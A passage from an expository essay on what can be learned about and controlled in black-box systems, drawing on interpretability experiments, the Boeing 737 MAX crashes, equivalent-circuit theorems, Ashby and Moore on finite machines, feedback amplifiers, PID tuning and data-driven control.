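The clearest evidence against the hypothesis comes from a study of a formula instead of a machine. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. The simplest version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed starting figure. Some participants saw these numbers, while others saw only the apartment's details and the predicted price. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

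In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the simple formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But this did not help them use the predictions better for ordinary apartments. They followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of a version with eight inputs, although on average everyone would have done better to copy the model's figure. People who saw the formula with all eight inputs made the largest errors, both in guessing the model's prediction and in estimating the price.

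The researchers also included a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment that the model was bound to overprice, because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula had the means to spot this error, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than those who saw the model as a black box. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, there was no reliable difference in how far people moved away from the prediction.

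In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model. The researchers measured how far each person then moved towards the model's figure:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| ÷ |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the model's prediction. A value of 1 means the person adopted the prediction, and 0.5 means they moved halfway to it. People gave the simple, visible formula no more weight than the eight-input black box. This time, seeing the formula did not make them worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

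Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, and that pricing the apartment first had made them look at it. They tested this in their fourth experiment by warning half of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who got no warning, people who saw the formula did worse than people who didn't, as before, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who were warned.

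When people were warned that the apartment was strange, those who could see the model's formula no longer did worse than those who could not, but they did no better either. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowing how a system works is most useful in unusual cases.

Part of the explanation may be that participants had different tasks in the two sets of experiments. The people at the control panel had passed a test on the mechanism, and they could easily tell there was a fault when the weapon did not fire. The people pricing apartments were shown a formula but had no reason to study it, and they could not recognize a wrong price by looking at it. They were also members of the public working for a small fee, so an estate agent might have used the formula better.

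The researchers themselves had used the formula well. They chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see how much weight the model put on bathrooms, and they note that such a weak point would have been harder to find in a black box. They had time to look for cases where the model would fail, but the participants worked through one apartment after another and did not look for them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

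Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly forced their noses down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The system moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. It relied on one sensor at a time and worked only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were retracted.

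On the first flight, Lion Air 610, the sensor gave a false reading. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, the two pilots' instruments disagreed about speed and height, and the nose kept dropping. Each time the captain corrected it with the switches on the column, MCAS stopped, then started again five seconds later. Pilots had a checklist for a runaway stabiliser, but they expected a runaway to be continuous.

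At one point the crew extended the flaps and the nose-down movements stopped, but they began again when the crew retracted the flaps. A pilot who knew how the flaps affected MCAS would have had a good reason to leave them extended. Knowing this kind of specific connection is what helped people at Kieras's control panel. Indonesian investigators concluded that the lack of guidance on MCAS in the manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond properly.

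Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They knew nothing about MCAS either, but they cut the electric power to the stabiliser, adjusted it by hand and landed safely in Jakarta. They only needed to recognise that the stabiliser was moving when it should not, and to know which switches would stop it.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS, and pilots received instructions to cut power to the stabiliser's electric motor if the nose kept dropping. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302, the second flight to crash, did so. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the stabiliser too stiff to move by hand. The crew turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They knew which switches stopped the system, but they also needed to know that at such a speed they had to bring the stabiliser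 back with the motor before cutting its power.

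## What do inputs and outputs reveal about the inside, and what do they hide?

Measurements at a box's terminals can be enough to predict everything it will do there without revealing what is inside. The standard example in electrical engineering is a theorem that the French telegraph engineer Léon Charles Thévenin published in 1883.

Take a sealed box with two terminals, and suppose it contains only resistors and sources of fixed strength, in any number and arrangement. With nothing connected, a voltmeter across the terminals reads 10 volts. When a thick wire joins them, 2 amperes flow through it. According to Thévenin's theorem, the box behaves at its terminals exactly like a 10-volt battery in series with a single resistor of 10 ÷ 2 = 5 ohms. An engineer who wants to connect a 15-ohm load can work out the current in advance:

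I = 10 ÷ (5 + 15) = 0.5 ampere

Two measurements are enough because the circuit is linear. The voltage V at the terminals falls in a straight line as the current I rises, and the two readings fix that line as V = 10 − 5I.

However, the readings do not show that the circuit is linear. Many laboratory power supplies hold their voltage steady until the current reaches a limit, then hold the current steady. A supply set to 10 volts and 2 amperes would give the same two readings, but it would send 10 ÷ 15 = 0.67 ampere through the 15-ohm load. A third measurement would distinguish this supply from a linear circuit, but some other curve would pass through all three points. The engineer can assume a straight line only because he already knows what kinds of component are in the box, which makes it a grey box for him.

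### What a thermometer adds

In 1926 the American engineer Edward Norton described another circuit that behaves the same way. It has a source that always delivers 2 amperes, with a 5-ohm resistor connected across it. If a load draws a current I, the remaining 2 − I flows through the resistor, so the voltage at the terminals is 5 × (2 − I), or 10 − 5I. This is the same line as Thévenin's, so no one can tell the two circuits apart by measuring voltage or current at the terminals.

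Inside the boxes, the difference is large. When nothing is connected, no current flows in Thévenin's circuit, but Norton's sends all 2 amperes through its own resistor, which gives off 2² × 5 = 20 watts of heat. That is about the power of a small soldering iron. For boxes built exactly like the two diagrams, the resistor inside gives off:

| Connected to the terminals | Thévenin's circuit | Norton's circuit |
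|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 watts | 20 watts |
| 15-ohm load | 1.25 watts | 11.25 watts |
| Thick wire | 20 watts | 0 watts |

Anyone with a thermometer could tell which box was which in a few minutes. Thévenin's theorem still holds, because it covers only voltages and currents at the terminals. Temperature is an output too, but the electrical description leaves it out. An engineer running the box from the mains might never notice the difference, but losing 20 watts whenever the box was idle would be too much for a battery-powered instrument.

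Ashby pointed out that every real system has an indefinitely large number of possible inputs and outputs, so an experimenter has to choose some before starting. Even the pattern of connections he finds depends on this choice. For example, two radio parts joined by an insulator are connected if he tests them by pushing, but not if he tests them with a current.

### Ashby's seventeen steps

Ashby worked out a procedure for studying a box about which the experimenter knows nothing, such as one that has fallen from a flying saucer. The experimenter decides which controls to move and which dials to read, and keeps a protocol, Ashby's word for the timed record of the box's input and output states. At 11.18 he does nothing, and the box hums at 240 cycles a second. At 11.19 he pushes a switch, and the hum rises to 480. At 11.20 he presses a button by accident, and the box gets 20°C hotter. The accident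 is as useful as a planned test, because someone who knows nothing about a box has no reason to prefer one input to another and might as well choose by throwing a die.

In Ashby's main example, the input has two settings, α and β, and the output has four readings, f, g, h and j. The experimenter makes 17 observations, in this order:

| Input | α | α | α | α | α | β | β | β | α | α | β | α | β | β | α | β | α |
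|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | g | j | f | f | f | f | h | h | h | j | f | h | j | f | h | j | f |

At the first observation the input was at α and the output at g, and by the second the output had changed to j. So g led to j under α. The record contains 16 such steps, and Ashby sorts them by the input and output at the start of each:

| Input | From f | From g | From h | From j |
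|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f, f, f | j | j, j, j | f, f |
| β | h, h, h | not observed | h, h | f, f |

No cell contains two different letters, so in this record the same input and output always led to the same next output. Ashby calls a box that behaves this way determinate. The experimenter can replace the record with seven rules and use them to predict sequences he has never tried. If the box is at f and he sets the input to β, then α, then β, it should go to h, then j, then back to f.

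Ashby reached these rules without any theory about what was in the box. He concluded that everything anyone can learn from a black box with given inputs and outputs comes from "re-coding the protocol; all that, and nothing more". Some of the rules have much better support than others. The box left f under β three times and went to h each time, so that rule could have failed but didn't, while the rule for g under α is based on a single step.

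The experimenter cannot fill the empty cell, because the box cannot return to g once it has left. The other three outputs lead only to one another under both inputs, whatever the sequence of settings. Ashby calls a state like this inaccessible. His most dramatic example is a new type of enemy mine that explodes during the investigation. An animal that learns has the same property, since it cannot go back to being untrained. A psychologist gets around this by starting again with another animal, much as the makers of proximity fuses fired some and issued others, which works to the extent that the animals or fuses are alike.

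### When the record does not repeat itself

Another of Ashby's examples is a box with only one input setting, whose output runs D G A H C L H C L H C F C. Here C leads to L twice and then to F, so the box, as the experimenter has described it, is not determinate.

The experimenter may have left out a variable. Ashby mentions a chemist whose results seem erratic until he accounts for traces of chloride. If no such variable turns up, the experimenter can look for regular averages over long stretches of the record instead of exact steps. He can also look further into the past, but this record is too short for that to help much. The second and third Cs follow the same four letters, so he has to go back five letters to tell them apart. A rule based on five letters would fit the record perfectly, but it would have only one example of each case, so the fit could easily be an accident.

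With more evidence, an observer can use a system's past as a good substitute for something he cannot see inside it. Ashby imagines visiting a friend whose dog runs to a corner and cringes when a car goes by. The friend explains that a car hit the dog six months ago. The accident must have left some trace in the dog's brain, and someone who could read that trace could explain the behavior without knowing about the accident. The visitor cannot read it, so he uses the accident to explain the behavior and says that the dog remembers. The toaster's owner also uses the past when he allows for a slice he toasted recently.

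Ashby concluded that memory is partly a relation between a system and its observer. Two people can disagree about whether a machine has a memory without either being wrong, if one can see a part that the other cannot.

### Different machines with the same table

A complete table of transitions shows how a box's states follow one another, but not what those states physically are. In Ashby's phrase, it identifies the mechanism "up to an isomorphism". Two machines are isomorphic if a one-to-one renaming of the inputs and states in one machine's table turns it into the other's.

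Ashby gives these two machines as an example. Machine M has inputs α and β, and machine N has inputs δ and ε:

| M | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | a | c | d | c |
| β | b | a | d | c |

| N | g | h | j | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | k | j | h | g |
| ε | k | h | g | g |

Machines M and N each have exactly one state that an input can leave unchanged. In M this is a, under input α, and in N it is h, under ε. If the machines match, h must be another name for a, and ε for α, so the remaining input δ must be β. Since β takes a to b and δ takes h to j, j must be b. In the same way, g is c and k is d. With these names the two tables are identical, though they look unrelated without them.

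The two machines can be made of entirely different things. Ashby describes a heavy wheel that turns in a trough of liquid, with a spring between it and the axle that an operator moves. Beside it he puts an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. Both obey an equation of the form

a(d²z/dt²) + b(dz/dt) + cz = w,

where w is the input and z the output. In the wheel, a stands for inertia, b for friction and c for the stiffness of the spring. In the circuit, a comes from the coil, b from the resistor and c from the capacitor. With suitable components and scales on the dials, the same inputs produce the same outputs for as long as anyone cares to test. An engineer who wants to know how a massive wheel will move, or one that nobody has built yet, can therefore build the circuit and read the answer from a meter.

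Even a table that gives every state its correct physical name would not settle how the parts connect. Ashby's example uses relays, switches that an electromagnet opens or closes. Suppose a circuit must carry current from p to q when relays X and Y are both on, and at no other time. The obvious design puts one contact from X and one from Y in series, so both must close. A designer could also put two contacts from Y in series with the one from X, or three, or fifty. A less obvious design follows a contact of X with two parallel branches, one that closes when Y is on and one that closes when X is off. Current can never flow through the second branch, because it closes only when the first contact is open. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had shown that any behaviour of a relay circuit can be produced by indefinitely many circuits. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning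 that the observed behaviour fits many different internal structures.

The differences can matter to someone who relies on the circuit. If the Y contact in the simplest design sticks shut, current will flow whenever X is on, and a test will reveal the fault. If a design has two Y contacts and one sticks shut, the other still interrupts the current when it should, so the circuit passes every test. A tester at p and q therefore cannot tell whether the circuit still has a working spare.

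### Which differences an observer can ignore

Nobody can record every detail of a large system, so observers have to treat some different states as the same. Ashby worked out when this is safe. In one example, a machine with five states and no changes of input goes from a to e, from c to a, and from d to b, while b and e stay where they are. An observer who cannot distinguish a from d, or b from e, calls the first pair K, the second pair M, and the remaining state L. He sees that K always goes to M, L always goes to K, and M stays where it is. To him the machine is simpler but still determinate.

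A second observer confuses different states. He calls a, b and c all P, and calls d and e both Q. He sees P sometimes change to Q and sometimes stay at P, depending on whether the machine was at a. He might reasonably think the machine is partly random, although nothing in it is random.

The first observer's knowledge is incomplete but, as Ashby puts it, complete within itself. Similarly, someone who knows that an even number times any whole number is even, and that odd times odd is odd, can work out whether a long product is even without being able to multiply. Wherever such a grouping exists, an observer can ignore the finer detail and still make his prediction. But he can't be sure from a short record that he has found one, because a state that would break the pattern may not have come up yet.

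### Predicting a whole from its boxes

Engineers often test components separately before joining them, which saves a great deal of work. Two boxes with 1,000 states each can have a million combined states, but testing them separately means covering only 2,000 at each input setting.

Ashby stated the conditions under which an experimenter can predict the behaviour of several joined boxes from the inputs and outputs of each. He must have a complete table of each box's responses, including its response to everything the other boxes could do to it. He must also know how the boxes are joined and how each link works. He can then work out the behaviour of the whole, which will have no new properties that he could not have predicted.

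Thévenin's theorem provides a simple case. Suppose the 10-volt box is joined, plus to plus and minus to minus, to a second box that gives 4 volts with nothing connected and 4 amperes through a thick wire. The second box is equivalent to 4 volts behind 1 ohm. The voltages oppose each other, so the current should be

(10 − 4) ÷ (5 + 1) = 1 ampere,

flowing out of the first box and into the second. The voltage at the terminals should be 5 volts.

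Suppose the second box also contains a perfect diode, which lets current flow out but not in. The tester measured this box correctly, but neither of his two tests would have revealed the diode, because any current in them flowed outwards. When the boxes are joined, the diode blocks the current that the first box would otherwise push into the second, so no current flows and the voltage is 10 instead of 5.

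An unnoticed link between the boxes can cause a similar failure. Suppose there is no diode and the first box is Norton's version. With 5 volts at the terminals, its resistor carries 1 ampere and gives off 5 watts of heat. If the boxes stand side by side, this heat may warm the second box and change its resistance. The wiring diagram would show the two wires between the boxes but not the heat.

Ashby used these conditions to answer people who say that a whole can have properties no one could predict from its parts. Ammonia and hydrogen chloride are both gases, but together they form a solid. Ashby replied that someone who knows only that a substance is a gas knows very little about it. A full study of a molecule as a black box would record its response to every arrangement of electrical and mechanical forces that could act on it, and a chemist with that knowledge could have predicted the solid.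 This is a good answer to the claim that such properties are unpredictable in principle. It is less useful in practice, because nobody has such a record for a molecule, and engineers come close to having one only for components designed to respond to a few inputs.

### Moore's experiments on hidden states

In most of Ashby's examples the dials show the state of the box. Edward F. Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, considered the harder case in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956; *Gedanken-experiments* are thought experiments). Moore's machines have a finite number of states. The present state and the input determine the next state, and the present state alone determines the output. Several states may produce the same output, so the experimenter often can't tell which one the machine is in.

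Suppose Ashby's 17-step box has a lamp instead of dials, and the lamp lights when the box is at h. Ignoring g, which never recurs, a dark lamp means the box could be at f or j. The experimenter can find out which by setting the input to β. If the box was at f, it moves to h and the lamp lights. If it was at j, it moves to f and the lamp stays dark.

Moore proved that such tests never have to be long if the experimenter already has the machine's table. If a machine has n states and some experiment can distinguish every pair, then n − 1 readings of the output are enough to distinguish any given pair. To prove this, Moore first grouped the states by output. There must be at least two groups, since otherwise the output would never change. He then split any group whose members go to different groups under the same input, and repeated this until no group could be split. Each round adds at least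 one group, and n states can't form more than n groups, so at most n − 2 inputs are needed after the first reading. The same argument shows that 2n − 1 readings are enough to distinguish two known machines with n states each, because the experimenter can treat them as one machine with 2n states.

An experiment can also destroy the information it was meant to find. The following machine has four states, and its lamp is lit only in state 4:

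| Input | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| β | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose the machine is in state 2, and the experimenter, who sees only a dark lamp, wants to identify the state. If he tries α, the lamp stays dark, which rules out state 1. But α moves the machine to state 1 from either 2 or 3, so no later test can show which of the two it started in. If he starts with β, he rules out 3 but can no longer separate 1 from 2. Moore proved that machines like this exist and compared the result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both a particle's position and its momentum. Given two copies of the machine in the same state, the experimenter could identify that state by trying α on one and β on the other.

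After either test he knows the machine is in state 1, and from then on he can predict everything it does. He can't work out which state it started in, but he doesn't need to if he only wants to operate it.

### Identifying a machine from outside

So far the experimenter has known the machine's table and has tried to find its state. If he has to find the table itself, whether he can depends on whether he knows an upper limit on the number of states.

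With a limit, there are only finitely many tables to consider. A machine with n states, m inputs and p possible outputs can have

n^(nm) × p^n

different tables. For four states, two inputs and a lamp that is on or off, this is 4⁸ × 2⁴ = 1,048,576, many of which differ only in the names of the states. The experimenter can take two tables that fit everything he has seen, apply inputs for which they predict different outputs, and cross out at least one of them. Moore showed that a finite experiment of this kind identifies the machine, up to the names of its states, provided that some sequence of inputs leads from every state to every other and that no two states behave identically. The first proviso is needed because a machine with a state like Ashby's g may leave it before the experimenter has tried both inputs there.

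He finds the smallest machine that behaves in the observed way. Moore proved that there is only one such machine, apart from the names of its states. The real box may contain far more. The smallest machine leaves out spare relay contacts and anything else that doesn't change the outputs, even a quantity that is growing towards the point where it will break something.

Without a limit on the number of states, no finite experiment is enough to determine how a box will behave. Suppose someone adds a hidden counter to Ashby's box, so that it follows the old table for 17 observations and then stays at f forever, whatever the input. It would produce the same record as the original. Extending the experiment to 1,000 steps would not help, because a box with a bigger counter could match the original for that long too. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine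 gives the same results but behaves differently later.

The limit therefore has to come from something other than the record, usually some knowledge of the inside. If an engineer knows that a box has 20 relays and nothing else that can store a state, he can conclude that it has at most 2²⁰ states, or about a million. He doesn't need to know how the relays connect.

### One code in a million

A finite experiment can still be far too long to carry out. An example is telling a keypad lock that opens on one six-digit code out of a million from a dummy that looks the same but never opens. The lock is simple. It has to track how many digits someone has entered and whether all of them were right so far, and then open or reset. Twelve states are enough: six with no mistake so far, five with a mistake, and one in which the lock is open.

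Someone who knows the code can tell the lock from the dummy by pressing six keys, but someone who doesn't may need to try all million codes, which would take almost 58 days at five seconds each. After about 83 minutes, he has tried 1,000 codes, or 0.1 per cent of them. If the lock is real and its code was chosen at random, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that all 1,000 will fail, so his failures are hardly any evidence that the box is a dummy.

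His 1,000 failures are very good evidence that the box will rarely open when people press keys at random. But he learns almost nothing from them about whether there is a code that always opens it, which is what a burglar or the owner of a safe wants to know. A designer can deliberately use the same arrangement to hide some behaviour from anyone who does not know what triggers it.

As with Thévenin's and Norton's circuits, watching one more output can make it much easier to learn what is inside. Suppose the lock still opens only for the correct code, but it also clicks faintly whenever someone presses the right digit in the right place, an output its designer overlooked. A listener can find the first digit in at most ten attempts and each of the other five in the same way, so he needs at most 60 attempts instead of a million.

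### Bunge's three problems

Bunge's 1963 theory of black boxes separates three tasks that these examples have mixed together. In the prediction problem, the investigator knows the input and how the box behaves, and has to find the output. In the inverse prediction problem, he knows the output and how the box behaves, and has to find the input. In the explanation problem, he knows only the inputs and outputs, and has to find out what kind of box could turn those inputs into those outputs.

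A complete description of a determinate box makes prediction straightforward. The engineer with the 10-volt box can calculate the current through any resistor connected to it. In this case he can also work backwards from the current to the resistance. If the current is 0.5 ampere, the external resistance must be 10 ÷ 0.5 − 5 = 15 ohms.

Inverse prediction, however, often has no single answer. The table for Ashby's 17-step box allows perfect prediction forwards, but if the box has just arrived at f, it may have come from f under α, from j under α or from j under β. The keypad lock is a more extreme case, since a door that stays shut is consistent with 999,999 different codes.

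Even when there is a unique answer in theory, measurement errors can make it useless. One of Bunge's examples is a damping box, which weakens whatever passes through it. Suppose such a box reduces a rapid 5-volt swing to 5 millivolts. To recover the input, the investigator has to multiply the output by 1,000, which also multiplies his error. If his meter is wrong by 10 millivolts, his estimate of the input is wrong by 10 volts, twice the size of the swing he was trying to measure. The same meter would be good enough for predicting the output from the input.

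The explanation problem is harder because the investigator does not have a description of the box. If the only outputs are voltage and current, Thévenin's and Norton's circuits are both correct answers, and so are infinitely many larger circuits. Bunge built his theory partly to find out how far a purely external approach could go, and he did not claim that such an approach could distinguish between these answers.

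When several mechanisms fit the same inputs and outputs, investigators use other knowledge to choose between them. Ashby mentions a doctor who tests the speech of a patient with brain damage to work out which mechanisms the damage has affected. The patient's answers alone would fit many mechanisms, but the doctor can rule out most of them using some knowledge of anatomy and experience with other patients.

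## Can a system be controlled without knowing what is inside it?

Often it can. Someone who cannot tell which of several mechanisms is inside a box may still be able to hold its output at a chosen value by measuring how far it is from that value and correcting the difference. This fails when the corrections arrive too late, when the box stops behaving as it did during testing, or when something harmful happens inside without affecting the output.

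### Feedback

A steam engine slows down when its load increases and speeds up when the steam pressure rises. Mindell describes the governor that counteracts both changes. The engine spins two balls, which swing outwards as it speeds up and move a linkage that reduces the flow of steam. If the engine runs too slowly, the balls drop and let in more steam. This is negative feedback, in which a measurement of the output changes the input to reduce the error. The crew of a gun director did the same when they brought drifting sights back onto an aircraft. The governor responds only to speed, so it works without anyone knowing whether the load or the steam caused the change.

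Feedback resists disturbances and variations in a system's own parameters, according to IEEE's *Negative feedback*. Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, used it against variations inside an amplifier. *Harold Black and the negative-feedback amplifier* (Kline, 1993) dates his idea to 2 August 1927. A long telephone line needed many amplifiers in a row, and each one's amplification drifted with the voltage of its power supply, so small drifts added up.

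Suppose an amplifier multiplies its input by A. A feedback circuit takes a fraction β of the output y and subtracts it from the incoming signal x, so the amplifier receives only x − βy. Then

y = A(x − βy), which gives y/x = A/(1 + Aβ).

With A = 100,000 and β = 0.01, the whole circuit multiplies its input by 99.90. If ageing parts halve A to 50,000, the figure falls only to 99.80. For any large A it is close to 1/β, or 100. (Black wrote the formula as μ/(1 − μβ), with the subtraction counted as part of β.)

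Using feedback to keep an amplifier's gain steady wastes most of its amplification. *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (Black, 1934) describes building amplifiers with, for example, 40 decibels more gain than necessary and using feedback to remove the excess. When Black raised the supply from 240 to 260 volts, the gain of such an amplifier changed by less than 0.01 decibels, compared with about 0.7 for a conventional design. The telephone company tried 70 of his amplifiers in a row at Morristown, New Jersey. If 70 conventional amplifiers had all drifted by 0.7 decibels in the same direction, the power at the end of the line would have changed by a factor of about 80,000, compared with less than 18 per cent for Black's.

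An engineer can use this circuit with only a rough idea of A, but must know β accurately, because if β drifts by 1 per cent, so does the gain. With Black's design, engineers had to know the behaviour of a small passive circuit instead of that of vacuum tubes, which vary, and the parts of a passive circuit can be much steadier.

### Corrections that arrive too late

Feedback can also create errors. Suppose the water in a shower is 10 degrees too cold, and the bather adjusts the tap once a second. Because of the delay in the pipe, each adjustment changes the temperature by some fraction of the error that she felt a second earlier. The table lists how many degrees too cold the water is if she corrects the whole error each time, and if she corrects half of it:

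| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole error | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Half the error | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.25 | 0 |

If she corrects the whole error, the water swings between too cold and too hot forever. If she corrects half, the swings die away. If she corrects one and a half times the error, the water is 20 degrees too hot by the third second, and the swings keep growing.

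Amplifiers with feedback have the same problem. A signal takes time to travel around the loop, and at some frequencies the delay turns the subtraction into an addition. The amplifier can then oscillate by itself, or "sing", usually at frequencies outside the range it is meant to carry. Black at first suspected that this would happen whenever a signal came back in step with itself and at least as strong as before. His experiments suggested something more complicated, so he took the problem to his colleague Harry Nyquist, who found a rule that is exact for linear amplifiers.

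To apply Nyquist's rule, the engineer measures how one trip around the loop changes the strength and timing of a signal at each frequency, then plots the results as a curve, together with its mirror image. The amplifier is stable if the curve does not enclose the point that stands for a signal returning unchanged. Black printed measured curves for two amplifiers, one stable and one unstable. The measurements were enough to predict which amplifier would oscillate on its own, without any calculation from the internal parts.

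### Tuning a controller by watching a pen

Factories had a similar problem with the controllers that regulated their temperatures, pressures and liquid levels. A typical controller recorded the measured value on a chart and used air pressure to open or close a valve. Its settings were adjustable, but few users knew how to choose them. The Taylor Instrument Companies saw this as a weakness of their product and so studied the problem at length, according to *Development of the PID controller* (Bennett, 1993).

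Two of the company's engineers, Ziegler and Nichols, published the result in *Optimum Settings for Automatic Controllers* (1942). They agreed that mathematics would be the most accurate approach, but thought the average engineer did not have time for it. They replaced it with experiments on the plant, the engineers' word for whatever a controller controls.

The main setting was the sensitivity, the change in air pressure for each inch the pen moved from its target. The user increased it until a small disturbance made the pen keep swinging by the same amount. Ziegler and Nichols called this value the ultimate sensitivity, Su. On their test plant, it was 10 pounds per square inch (psi) per inch of pen movement, and each swing took 0.8 minutes, the period Pu. They recommended half the ultimate sensitivity, which made each swing about a quarter the size of the one before.

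A controller that uses only sensitivity has another fault. It holds the valve in a new position only while the pen is away from the target. When the plant's load changed so that the valve needed another 2.8 psi, the pen settled 2.8 ÷ 5 = 0.56 inches off target and stayed there. Better controllers had an "automatic reset", which went on moving the valve for as long as any error remained. Some also had "pre-act", which added a correction in proportion to the pen's speed. Engineers now call the combination PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative. The recommended settings were:

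| Type of control | Sensitivity | Reset rate (per minute) | Pre-act time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.5 Su | none | none |
| With reset | 0.45 Su | 1.2/Pu | none |
| With reset and pre-act | 0.6 Su | 2/Pu | Pu/8 |

Ziegler and Nichols called these settings approximate. Their test plant tolerated a sensitivity of 0.9 Su once they had added pre-act, and the pen's largest departure from its target after a load change fell by 71 per cent.

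They also described a test that avoids making the plant oscillate. The user disconnects the controller, suddenly changes the pressure on the valve by F and watches the pen trace an S-shaped curve. Let R be the curve's steepest slope, and let L be the delay before a straight line drawn along that steepest part leaves the starting level. On the same plant F was 1.7 psi, R was 1.7 inches a minute and L was 0.2 minutes. The recommended sensitivity is

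F ÷ (R × L) = 1.7 ÷ (1.7 × 0.2) = 5 psi per inch,

the same as half of the ultimate sensitivity.

The delay L combines the lags of the valve, the thermometer and the equipment between them. Ziegler and Nichols considered it very hard to calculate each lag and add them up, but they could read the total directly from the pen's curve. A user who only wants to set the dials does not need to know the individual lags.

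The two engineers published results for a single plant and kept their laboratory and field data for a later paper, so their article is weak evidence that the rules work everywhere. Universities still teach the rules, but the University of Utah's *Notes PID Tuning* warns that the settings usually make the output overshoot its target by quite a bit, and that the user will probably want to make small adjustments afterwards.

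A more serious warning in the original article is that a controller that works perfectly at one load may start to oscillate at another, because the plant responds more strongly to its valve there. Ziegler and Nichols advised tuning at the most difficult load and accepting slower control at the others. To follow this advice, the user has to find out which load that is, either by testing them all or by understanding the plant.

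### Working out an equation from a record

Ziegler and Nichols reduced a plant to two numbers. With an equation for its behaviour, a controller can calculate the input that will produce a particular output. Suppose an engineer assumes that a plant follows the rule

y(next) = a·y + b·u,

where y is the output and u the input, and that it starts at rest. He sets u to 1 and then to 0, and reads y = 0, 1, 0.5. At the first step 1 = a·0 + b·1, so b = 1. At the second, 0.5 = a·1 + b·0, so a = 0.5. To bring the output from 0.5 to zero in one step he needs 0 = 0.5 × 0.5 + u, so he sets u to −0.25.

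Engineers call this kind of work system identification. Their readings contain errors, so they take many more than there are unknown numbers in the equation and choose the values that fit best overall. They call the result a grey-box model if the form of the equation comes from physics, and a black-box model if they chose the form only because it is convenient and fits. Wiener's method of imitating a box with weighted white boxes is an early example of black-box modelling.

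The engineer's three readings fix a and b only because he has assumed the form of the equation. Suppose the plant also responds to the reading before last:

y(next) = 0.5y + u + 0.8y(previous).

This plant gives the same readings from rest, 0, 1 and 0.5, because the extra term has been multiplying zero. When the engineer sets u to −0.25, the output goes to 0.8 instead of zero. He can recover through feedback if he keeps applying his rule, u = −0.5y. The next outputs are 0.4, 0.64, 0.32 and 0.51, and they slowly die away. His controller still works even though his model is wrong, but much less well than he calculated.

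Even a large error in a model can make almost no difference to control. Suppose a tank leaks in proportion to its level, and a model of it leaves out the leak. If water flows into the empty tank at one unit a second, and the leak removes one unit a second when the level is 1, the real level settles at 1, while the model predicts a level of 10 after ten seconds. But if a controller sets the inflow to 99 times the amount by which the level falls short of a target of 1, the real tank settles at 0.99 and the model predicts 1. The model is therefore good enough for keeping the tank near its target, though not for working out how much water leaks.

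The quality of the data depends on the inputs as well as the number of readings. Suppose an operator has always set u to −0.25y, and the output has fallen to a quarter of its value at each step. The record shows that a − 0.25b = 0.25. The values a = 0.5 and b = 1 satisfy this, but so do a = 0 and b = −1. With the second pair, a positive input would lower the output instead of raising it. No one could tell from this record, however long, which way to turn the valve, because the operator always followed the same rule.

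### Controlling without an equation

In 2005 the control theorist Jan Willems and three colleagues published a result, now known as the fundamental lemma, that lets an engineer control a linear system without an equation describing it. It works because adding scaled copies of a linear system's recorded behaviour gives behaviour that the system could also produce.

The record of the simple plant contains a rise and a fall. Under an input of 1 the output rose from 0 to 1, and under an input of 0 it fell from 1 to 0.5. Multiply everything in the rise by −0.25, multiply everything in the fall by 0.5, and add them:

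input: −0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = −0.25
output before: −0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
output after: −0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0

So an input of −0.25 takes the output from 0.5 to zero. The engineer found the same answer before, but this time he has not calculated a or b.

Willems and his colleagues proved that a single record can be enough to do this for any manoeuvre of a given length L. The system must be linear, unchanging over time, and controllable, meaning that some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. The inputs in the record must also be varied enough. If the system's state consists of n numbers, the inputs must be "persistently exciting" of order L + n. Then every possible L-step manoeuvre is a weighted sum of L-step pieces of the record, and every such sum is a possible manoeuvre.

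Inputs are persistently exciting of order k if no set of k weights, other than all zeros, makes the weighted sum of every k consecutive inputs equal zero. A constant input fails at order 2 because each value minus the next is zero. To plan 20 steps for a system with one input and ten state variables, the engineer needs inputs that are persistently exciting of order 30, which takes at least 59 input readings.

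He must therefore know n, or at least an upper limit on it, to tell whether he has enough data. He needs the limit again when he uses the record. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Data-Driven Modeling and Control* (2020) explains that he can fix the system's starting state only by matching its recent inputs and outputs over at least as many steps as there are state variables. The plant that responded to the reading before last shows what can happen if he sets the limit too low. As with the finite-state machines that Moore studied, the limit has to come from outside the record.

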